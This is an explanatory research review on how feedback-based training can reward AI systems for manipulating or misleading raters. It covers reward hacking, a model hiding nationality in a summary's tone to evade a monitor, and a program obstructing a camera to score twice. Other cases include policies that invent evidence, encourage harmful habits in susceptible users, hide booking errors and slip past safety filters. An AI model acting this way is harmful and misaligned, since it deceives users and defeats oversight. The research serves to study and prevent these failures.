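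One test by Krueger and colleagues is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round and adds one point to the next. A program that always defects scores −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates scores 0. But training is based only on the current round's score, which is always higher if the program defects. The researchers wanted it to defect, because cooperating means giving up points now to improve its own future situation.

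In another test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero on the next round, which makes it easy to predict. A program that deliberately makes this mistake has learned to change its future data.

Programs trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often failed. Selection favors a program that happens to cooperate, because its earlier cooperation has already raised its score by the time scores are compared. The individual updates still push the program toward defecting, but selection can outweigh them.

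Selection revealed the incentive even when it was applied after every round, which gave it no longer a time horizon than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a program that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation correlates with high scores. They found a similar effect in Q-learning without selection, where the program ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only when they gave the program a misleading first memory and a favorable starting position. Without those, it always learned to defect.

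The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every round, so the benefit of cooperating goes to another program. In most settings, this brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training, but with small populations and very frequent selection, programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers a topic made them more interested in it, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, with or without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner and changed readers' interests more. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection was associated with larger changes only above 60% accuracy. Context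 swapping didn't help here, perhaps because the copies of the site became different and needed different recommendations.

Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated readers to change, so the simulation provides little evidence about how strongly real readers respond. It does show that selecting recommenders for accuracy alone can favor those that make their audience easier to predict.

A company that tests several chatbot versions for a month and keeps the one that users rate best is also running a round of selection. The pressure is probably much weaker than in these experiments, because a company compares fewer versions less often, and failures in the prisoner's dilemma required large populations and frequent selection. The company could weaken the effect further by moving users between versions during the trial, which is a form of context swapping. Paid raters who see a mix of outputs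 from many models are already in a similar position.

### Reward models fitted to people who have already changed

Suppose developers fit a reward model to raters whose standards have shifted, then freeze the model. Changing raters can't affect the frozen model's scores, so training doesn't reward the policy for doing it. The policy still benefits from the earlier shift, because the model rewards whatever the changed raters liked.

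Training on changed preferences can preserve a change that people would otherwise have outgrown. If developers fitted the reward model to Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories, the best policy would be to keep showing them to him. If he lost interest, the best policy would be to convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They warn that collecting new labels may not solve the problem, because a converted Bob would again ask for conspiracy theories.

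Freezing the reward model doesn't prevent influence as a side effect either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A reward model fitted to his ambition rewards an assistant for encouraging him over a long period. He becomes a poet, and his new self would rate the result −10 at every step. Unlike the estate agent, the assistant gets no reward from the new standards it has produced, because the frozen model still scores by his original ambition.

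A policy can't exploit how raters learn while it trains against a frozen reward model, unless the reward model has learned how earlier turns affect ratings. In that case, a policy trained on whole conversations could exploit that effect with no human rater present.

### Training with a short horizon on purpose

If training over long horizons can reward a policy for influencing its rater, developers could train over short ones and find another way to teach the policy to plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested such a method at Google DeepMind. Each action earns only its own immediate reward, plus an overseer's approval if it seems likely to be useful later. The policy can still learn long-term plans, provided the overseer recognizes each step as sensible when it happens. This fits the finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that people's feedback often already reflects how much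 an action improves on the learner's usual behavior.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the tests credit for the code's later success, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its code scored well in training but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With short-horizon training and the same rewards, the model scored lower in training but wrote better code. The first model's behavior resembles lowering a rater's expectations, because it used one output to make the next easier to approve, although no person's standards changed in this experiment.

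In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application, then made a decision from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The short-horizon model did not learn to do this.

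A simpler experiment varied the horizon directly. A program earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. With a horizon of one step, the program pushed in one block, as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to obstruct the camera and then score twice.

The method depends on approving an action before seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden signals about nationality returned. With a chatbot, the equivalent mistake would be letting raters judge an early turn after reading the whole conversation, because a turn that set up a trick would then get credit for it.

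With short horizons, the policy can't learn a good plan that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones. The method also can't stop a policy from gaining approval with one flattering or misleading answer. Their analysis shows that even a policy trained one step at a time has an incentive to make a human rater think its action will turn out well.

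## The dispute over whether RLHF taught models to mislead timed evaluators

A policy trained on one response at a time can still earn reward by making a bad answer look good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people check a model's answers from before and after training. People approved more answers after training, although hardly any more were correct. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that faults in the training setup may explain much of the result.

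### Two tasks and three rewards

In the question-answering task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem (34 on average). Both policies started from small open models with 7 billion parameters.

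Wen and colleagues trained separate question-answering policies on two reward models. One imitated human judgments collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which people judged arguments about similar passages. The other was a general model fitted to preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests supplied with the problem. This reward used no human labels, but its correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

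After training, 35 evaluators hired online had three minutes to check each question-answering output. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would have taken about 15 minutes. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

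### More approval and more mistakes

The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from both the starting model and the trained policy:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
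| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it compares how convincing their errors were on the same questions.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, partly because "unsure" counted as disagreement even when the output was right. The evaluators probably also approved fewer right answers in that setting. About half the answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in approval of wrong answers should by itself have raised overall approval by about 12 points, but overall approval rose by only 6. Training seems to have made all the answers more appealing and also made right answers harder to tell from wrong ones.

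Error rates rose for 71% to 76% of the people checking answers and for nine of the ten students, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. The evidence for the students is only just significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the starting model's, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result either.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Those policies gave more correct outputs, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

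### How the wrong answers got through

The evaluators explained their judgments in writing. Both the starting model and the trained policy invented evidence when answering questions, but the trained policy's was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the trained policy had made up the statistics. It also selected real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending another, which made its errors easier to notice. The trained policy argued more consistently, and its logical errors were subtler.

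Wrong programs from the trained policy often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on testing. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 33% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the starting model's. The evaluator spotted the error in the starting model's clearly organized program but approved the trained policy's program after it passed three tests.

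Some of this could happen without the policy learning anything specifically misleading. If training removes the errors that simple tests catch, people who write simple tests will miss the errors that remain. The tangled code is harder to explain this way, since the reward didn't depend on whether anyone could read the program.

### Missing stories and cut-off programs

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on the experiment. When they reran the training code for the question-answering task, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

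Chandna and colleagues traced this to the length limits in the code. During training, the policy saw only about the first tenth of an average story. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set as insufficient. A policy that can't find the right answer because the information is missing can still learn to argue well for a guess.

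The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. Without the story, they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The stories were also missing when the task-specific reward model was trained on human judgments. Chandna and colleagues consider the missing text a serious bug that any developer would try to avoid, and note that the original paper doesn't mention it.

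The programming task had milder flaws. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the policy to write dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect in programming.

### The rerun

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, so they needed a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

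To separate the effect of the missing text from the other changes, Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story matters a great deal. But the reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling as the training reward rises, disappeared even though the text was still missing. This undercuts their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for it.

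Their definition is also narrower than the original claim. Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, and accuracy originally fell by only about two points. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance still fits the original claim, at least when approval means the reward model's approval.

### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues reply, in the online version of the critique, that they deliberately used flawed rewards to see what happens when a policy trains on poor supervision. They say they neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a person with too little time to check a long document. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading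 laboratories may still have to do this.

They cite two earlier studies in which human judges also couldn't read the story. One supplied the judgments behind their task-specific reward model. In the other, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges questioned an expert who had read the story and might be arguing for the wrong answer. But those judges could ask for more evidence, and the software marked genuine quotations from the story. Without such a check, a reward model may score an invented quotation as highly as a real one. The comparison therefore supports hiding the story, but not removing every other way to check an argument.

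### What the critique leaves standing

The critique most weakens the question-answering result with the general reward model. Its effect on the task-specific version is less certain because Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that version, though it was missing the same text and its reward model was trained without the stories. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either, and its reward never depended on a reward model that lacked information. Programming is now the stronger of the two demonstrations, though its evidence comes from ten students and a reward that only simulates human feedback.

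Chandna and colleagues collected no new human judgments, so the finding that people misjudged the original outputs stands. They also did not test whether people would judge their improved policy's outputs more accurately. That policy was still wrong 28% of the time, and its remaining errors could be more convincing than the ones it made before training.

The dispute is therefore mainly about whether ordinary RLHF would produce the same effect. The experiment shows that a policy trained on a reward that can't check facts may produce errors that people miss. It provides little evidence about how often this happens when the policy and reward model have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed products trained on users' feedback, but they doubt that this experiment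 is very informative about training on paid annotators' feedback.

### What the design can show about learning

Even if the critique were wrong on every point, the experiment would be evidence about evaluators' fixed weaknesses, not about whether policies exploit how raters learn. The policy was trained on single responses against a fixed reward, and training ended before the evaluators saw its outputs, so it was never rewarded for changing the evaluators.

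The evaluation also left little room for effects of learning. Wen and colleagues assigned questions at random, showed each evaluator a question only once and hid which model had written the output. An evaluator who had just caught an invented quotation couldn't tell whether the next answer came from the same model. These precautions make the comparison between the models fairer, but they also prevent evaluators from forming separate expectations of each model. A made-up statistic can still fool evaluators under these conditions, because they don't need to have read anything else by the policy to believe it.

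Evaluators may still have changed as they worked, and their error rates by trial number would show it. If they were learning to recognize the trained policy's tactics, the gap between their error rates for the two models would shrink. Fatigue would probably raise both rates, so the gap is more informative than either rate alone. The programming data might be too sparse to detect such a change. If one student judged each of the trained policy's 250 programs, comparing the first and second halves of the judgments would reliably detect only changes of about 18 percentage points or more.

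In a stronger test, evaluators would first review many outputs from one of the two models, assigned at random, and then all judge the same new set. If evaluators who had reviewed the trained policy's outputs then missed more of its errors than the other evaluators did, exposure to it had made them less vigilant, whereas if they missed fewer, they had learned what to look for.

Michael and colleagues gave their judges a chance to learn by showing them the right answer after every session and discussing mistakes with them. Dishonest human experts still fooled the judges 40% of the time. That figure pools sessions held over several months, so it doesn't show whether the judges improved.

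### Ten questions with the same persuader

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured changes over repeated exposure. Each participant answered ten quiz questions for money while chatting with one persuader. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The persuader was either another person, paid for succeeding, or a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment).

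Claude was more persuasive than people at first, but its advantage shrank by about one percentage point per question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Participants' rate of following it there fell by 1.58 points per question. Given the overall average of 46%, that implies a fall from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth. The rate did not decline significantly when Claude argued for the right answer. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3 found a similar pattern, while human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start.

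Participants seem to have learned from seeing through Claude's false arguments. Liu and colleagues looked at cases in which a participant remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After such a case, participants followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of this difference may reflect who the participants were, since skeptical or knowledgeable people are more likely to see through a false argument.

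In this study, experience with a misleading model made people harder to mislead. But participants could catch Claude only when they already had a good idea of the answer, so raters who can't check answers would have fewer chances to learn that a model is misleading them. Claude was also told to persuade participants and wasn't trained on their reactions. It couldn't choose when to mislead them, unlike the assistant built by Musaffar and colleagues, which timed its lies using a model of the team's trust.

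## Language models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models over many rounds on the approval of the simulated users the models had just talked to. The quiz experiment with Claude involved no such training.

### Rounds of simulated thumbs

The main policy began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, it talked with many simulated users, and another language model predicted how each user would score each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the policy on both groups using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The next round used the updated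 policy.

They used four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | A user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To pretend the booking worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | An undecided user asks whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
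| Political questions | A user's question reveals their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had shown almost none outside the action-advice setting. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

The setups made some of this behavior easy to learn. In the booking setting, the policy's instructions pointed out that users would not know about an error unless the policy mentioned it, and the rating model's instructions said that users dislike errors. The simulated users also followed the same instructions in every round, even as the policy changed.

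### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Not everyone struggling with gambling would probably reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into susceptible users and others. In the overspending scenario, for example, susceptible users wanted the chatbot to approve of their spending, and the others wanted it to tell them to stop. The policy also received notes about each user, with hints that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

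Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It gave opposite advice when the researchers wrote two descriptions that differed only in character traits.

The policy could also learn to use a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned to use this cue faster than it had learned to use gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only by how the conversation continued. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

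This is a form of closed-loop steering, but the policy identifies a type of user with fixed tastes and doesn't track how anyone's tastes change. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target unless they chat with the model themselves, in which case their messages can reveal something about them.

Targeting also makes the harm harder to find. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the policy scored the same as the starting model on public tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language. Those tests didn't include the cues that set off the harmful behavior.

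### Two remedies and how they backfired

The researchers first mixed examples from public safety datasets into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to stop the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. But they improved the policy's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the policy was safer than it was.

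The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, one user who wanted to fly to Bali had mentioned worrying about monkeys at the temples. After the flight search failed, the policy planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys.

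The filter missed many such replies, even though its input included the failed search and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed most of the clearly harmful ones, but the policy still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

### Advice that changes the user

In the action-advice setting, the policy's first reply can change what the user does, which affects how the user rates the second reply. Each conversation has five steps:

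1. The user asks whether to try something, such as online bingo, and the policy replies.
2. Another language model estimates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely the user now is to do it.
3. A program converts the estimate into a probability and decides at random whether the user goes ahead.
4. The user reports what they did and how it felt. The script makes the harmful choice a good experience.
5. The policy replies again, and the rating model scores that reply as an emotional user would.

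Each conversation's score is the average of the ratings for its two replies, and training uses both replies in a top-scoring conversation as good examples. Suppose the user rates both replies 6 when the first is cautious. When the first reply instead encourages the user to play bingo, it gets only a 5, but the user enjoys the game and gives the next reply an 8. The second conversation has the higher average, 6.5 compared with 6, so training makes the encouraging first reply more likely.

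Of the language-model experiments, this one comes closest to showing a policy exploit a change in the rater. The policy's output alters the user's mood, the mood raises a later rating, and training credits the earlier output. This gives the policy a small incentive to influence the user, with a horizon of two replies. The second reply would lose its advantage with a new rater who hadn't just enjoyed the bingo, so by the shuffling test the policy isn't relying only on a fixed weakness.

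But the simulated user doesn't learn. The researchers decided in advance that the harmful action would feel good and that feeling good would lead to higher ratings. The user doesn't update its expectations after each prediction error or adjust its standards to the quality of earlier answers. A real user might regret the bingo a week later and trust the chatbot less, but the script ends after the second reply.

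It is also unclear how much the second rating mattered, because some users may have liked the encouraging reply as soon as they read it. Training another policy on the first rating alone would show how much of the behavior depends on the second.

Williams and colleagues draw a similar distinction by calling the behavior "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", because tampering suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective.

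They acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that lead to higher ratings. They aimed to show that such behavior can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. Repeatedly deploying such models to real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users give feedback like this, because the policy needed only 2% of users to do so. This argument is reasonable for people who reward harmful encouragement, but it doesn't help show that a policy can learn how a person's standards change.

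### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering is the best-documented case of user feedback contributing to a failure in a real product. The update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem, but it doesn't estimate how much of the problem the feedback caused.

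OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, but it included a trial with a small number of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The thumbs ratings had also been part of the training signal, so a policy that had learned to win approval by flattery would look good in the trial too. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old model on Monday, so users' standards had little time to change.

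OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior. It also said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it was revising how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This weighting could penalize praise that users soon tire of. But if training rewards long-term satisfaction, a policy could earn more reward by changing what satisfies people.

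### Hearts at Meta and thumbs at Anthropic

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's training on user approval in more detail. Meta fitted a reward model to the heart reactions that people give replies from the Meta AI chatbot. It combined this model's score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and trained two policies with different weights on the heart score. In a live test, users gave hearts 9.7% more often with the lower weight and 28% more often with the higher one.

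When training put too much weight on heart reactions, the policy learned to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the farewells exploited an existing habit. The reward model also receives up to ten turns of conversation before each reply, so a policy trained on whole conversations could in principle learn to write replies that make a heart more likely later.

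Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. They considered other signals, such as whether a user returns the next day, but warned that long-term signals are much harder to predict from a model's responses.

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, whereas Williams and colleagues scored every simulated reply. But a large product can still collect many hearts, and Meta's training set of a million labeled replies included about 100,000 with hearts. If 2% of those hearts came from unusually susceptible users, they would have supplied about 2,000 examples. Whether a policy could target these users would depend on how clearly their messages distinguished them from other users.

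Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to leave personal judgments and decisions to the AI. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

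The share of these conversations in the rated data also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that different people may have been giving feedback or that users may have come to trust AI more. Growing trust would be a change in the raters themselves. Detecting it would require following the same users over time, but this study examined each conversation separately.

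### People learn an AI's bias

Experiments show that using a biased AI can change people's judgment. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but earlier participants had called 53% of them sad. A neural network trained on those answers exaggerated the bias, calling 65% of the groups sad.

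New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. Before they had seen any of the network's answers, they called 49.9% of the groups sad. Once they began seeing them, they called an average of 56.3% sad in their first answers, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave those first answers before seeing the network's response to the same faces, so they had absorbed its bias instead of copying individual answers. People who saw other participants' answers showed no such drift.

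In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates to the right, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them about equally. A computational model of learning also supported the conclusion that people had learned the bias.

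If raters absorbed a policy's bias in this way, they might start to approve of answers they would once have marked as wrong. Glickman and Sharot found that their participants' judgments changed, but they didn't test whether people then rated the AI more highly. They also didn't train either system on people's reactions to it.

### How ratings change over weeks of use

People often respond well to agreeable AI at first. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people reported 6% to 9% more trust in a sycophantic model than in a less agreeable one, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed their opinions with an AI rated a strongly sycophantic version 4.47 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 3.66 for an objective version. But an ordinary version had the highest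 average ratings for satisfaction and trust, so more agreement doesn't always lead to more approval.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured how users' ratings of a model change with experience. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama 3.1, which ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They set the warmth by adjusting the model's internal activity rather than its instructions. Participants talked with their assigned version every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation.

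In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions had risen by 0.19. If both trends continued at the same rate, the lead would disappear after about 31 sessions, though people might get used to each style well before then. Throughout the month, people rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful.

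Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that a model's behavior can change how the same people rate it later. It doesn't show that their standards changed, because everyone rated their own conversations. People with the same standards may still enjoy a joke less after hearing it many times.

The decline in ratings works against a policy that relies on warmth. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically use in training overestimate people's long-term approval of such behavior. Training on ratings from later sessions would therefore reward warmth less, but training on whether people come back might reward it just as much. By the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions rated their wish for future AI companionship about 6 points higher. Among all participants, 23% grew sadder about ending conversations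 while coming to like the AI less. A policy could therefore keep users returning even as their ratings fell.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week American experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those assigned an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions. The sycophantic version made people feel more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral version. Other ratings after each session, such as mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly.

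In the British study, by contrast, people felt less understood over the weeks, especially with the warm versions. The two studies used different questions, and warmth isn't the same as agreement. But their conflicting results suggest that changes in users' ratings may not be predictable enough to exploit.

People who used the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 vs. 5.70 on a 7-point scale). Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being easily understood by an AI can raise the standard by which people judge one another. If it also raised the standard for other chatbots, people used to constant agreement would rate a neutral answer lower than newcomers would, but the experiment didn't test this. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, but each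 had talked with it for only three turns.

A trend within one group can also be misleading without a comparison. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that people who used a sycophantic AI for three weeks increasingly treated it as an authority on subjective personal questions (p = 0.03), while the trend in a group with a balanced AI was not significant (p = 0.19). However, the trends did not differ significantly across all the groups (p = 0.99), so sycophancy may not have contributed to the increase.

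Kirk's and Ibrahim's teams both measured how people's ratings of an AI changed with use, but neither trained the AI on those ratings. Each participant also used the same style of AI throughout, so the experiments can't show whether a chatbot would earn higher ratings by starting cold and becoming warm later, much as an estate agent makes later houses look better by showing damp ones first.
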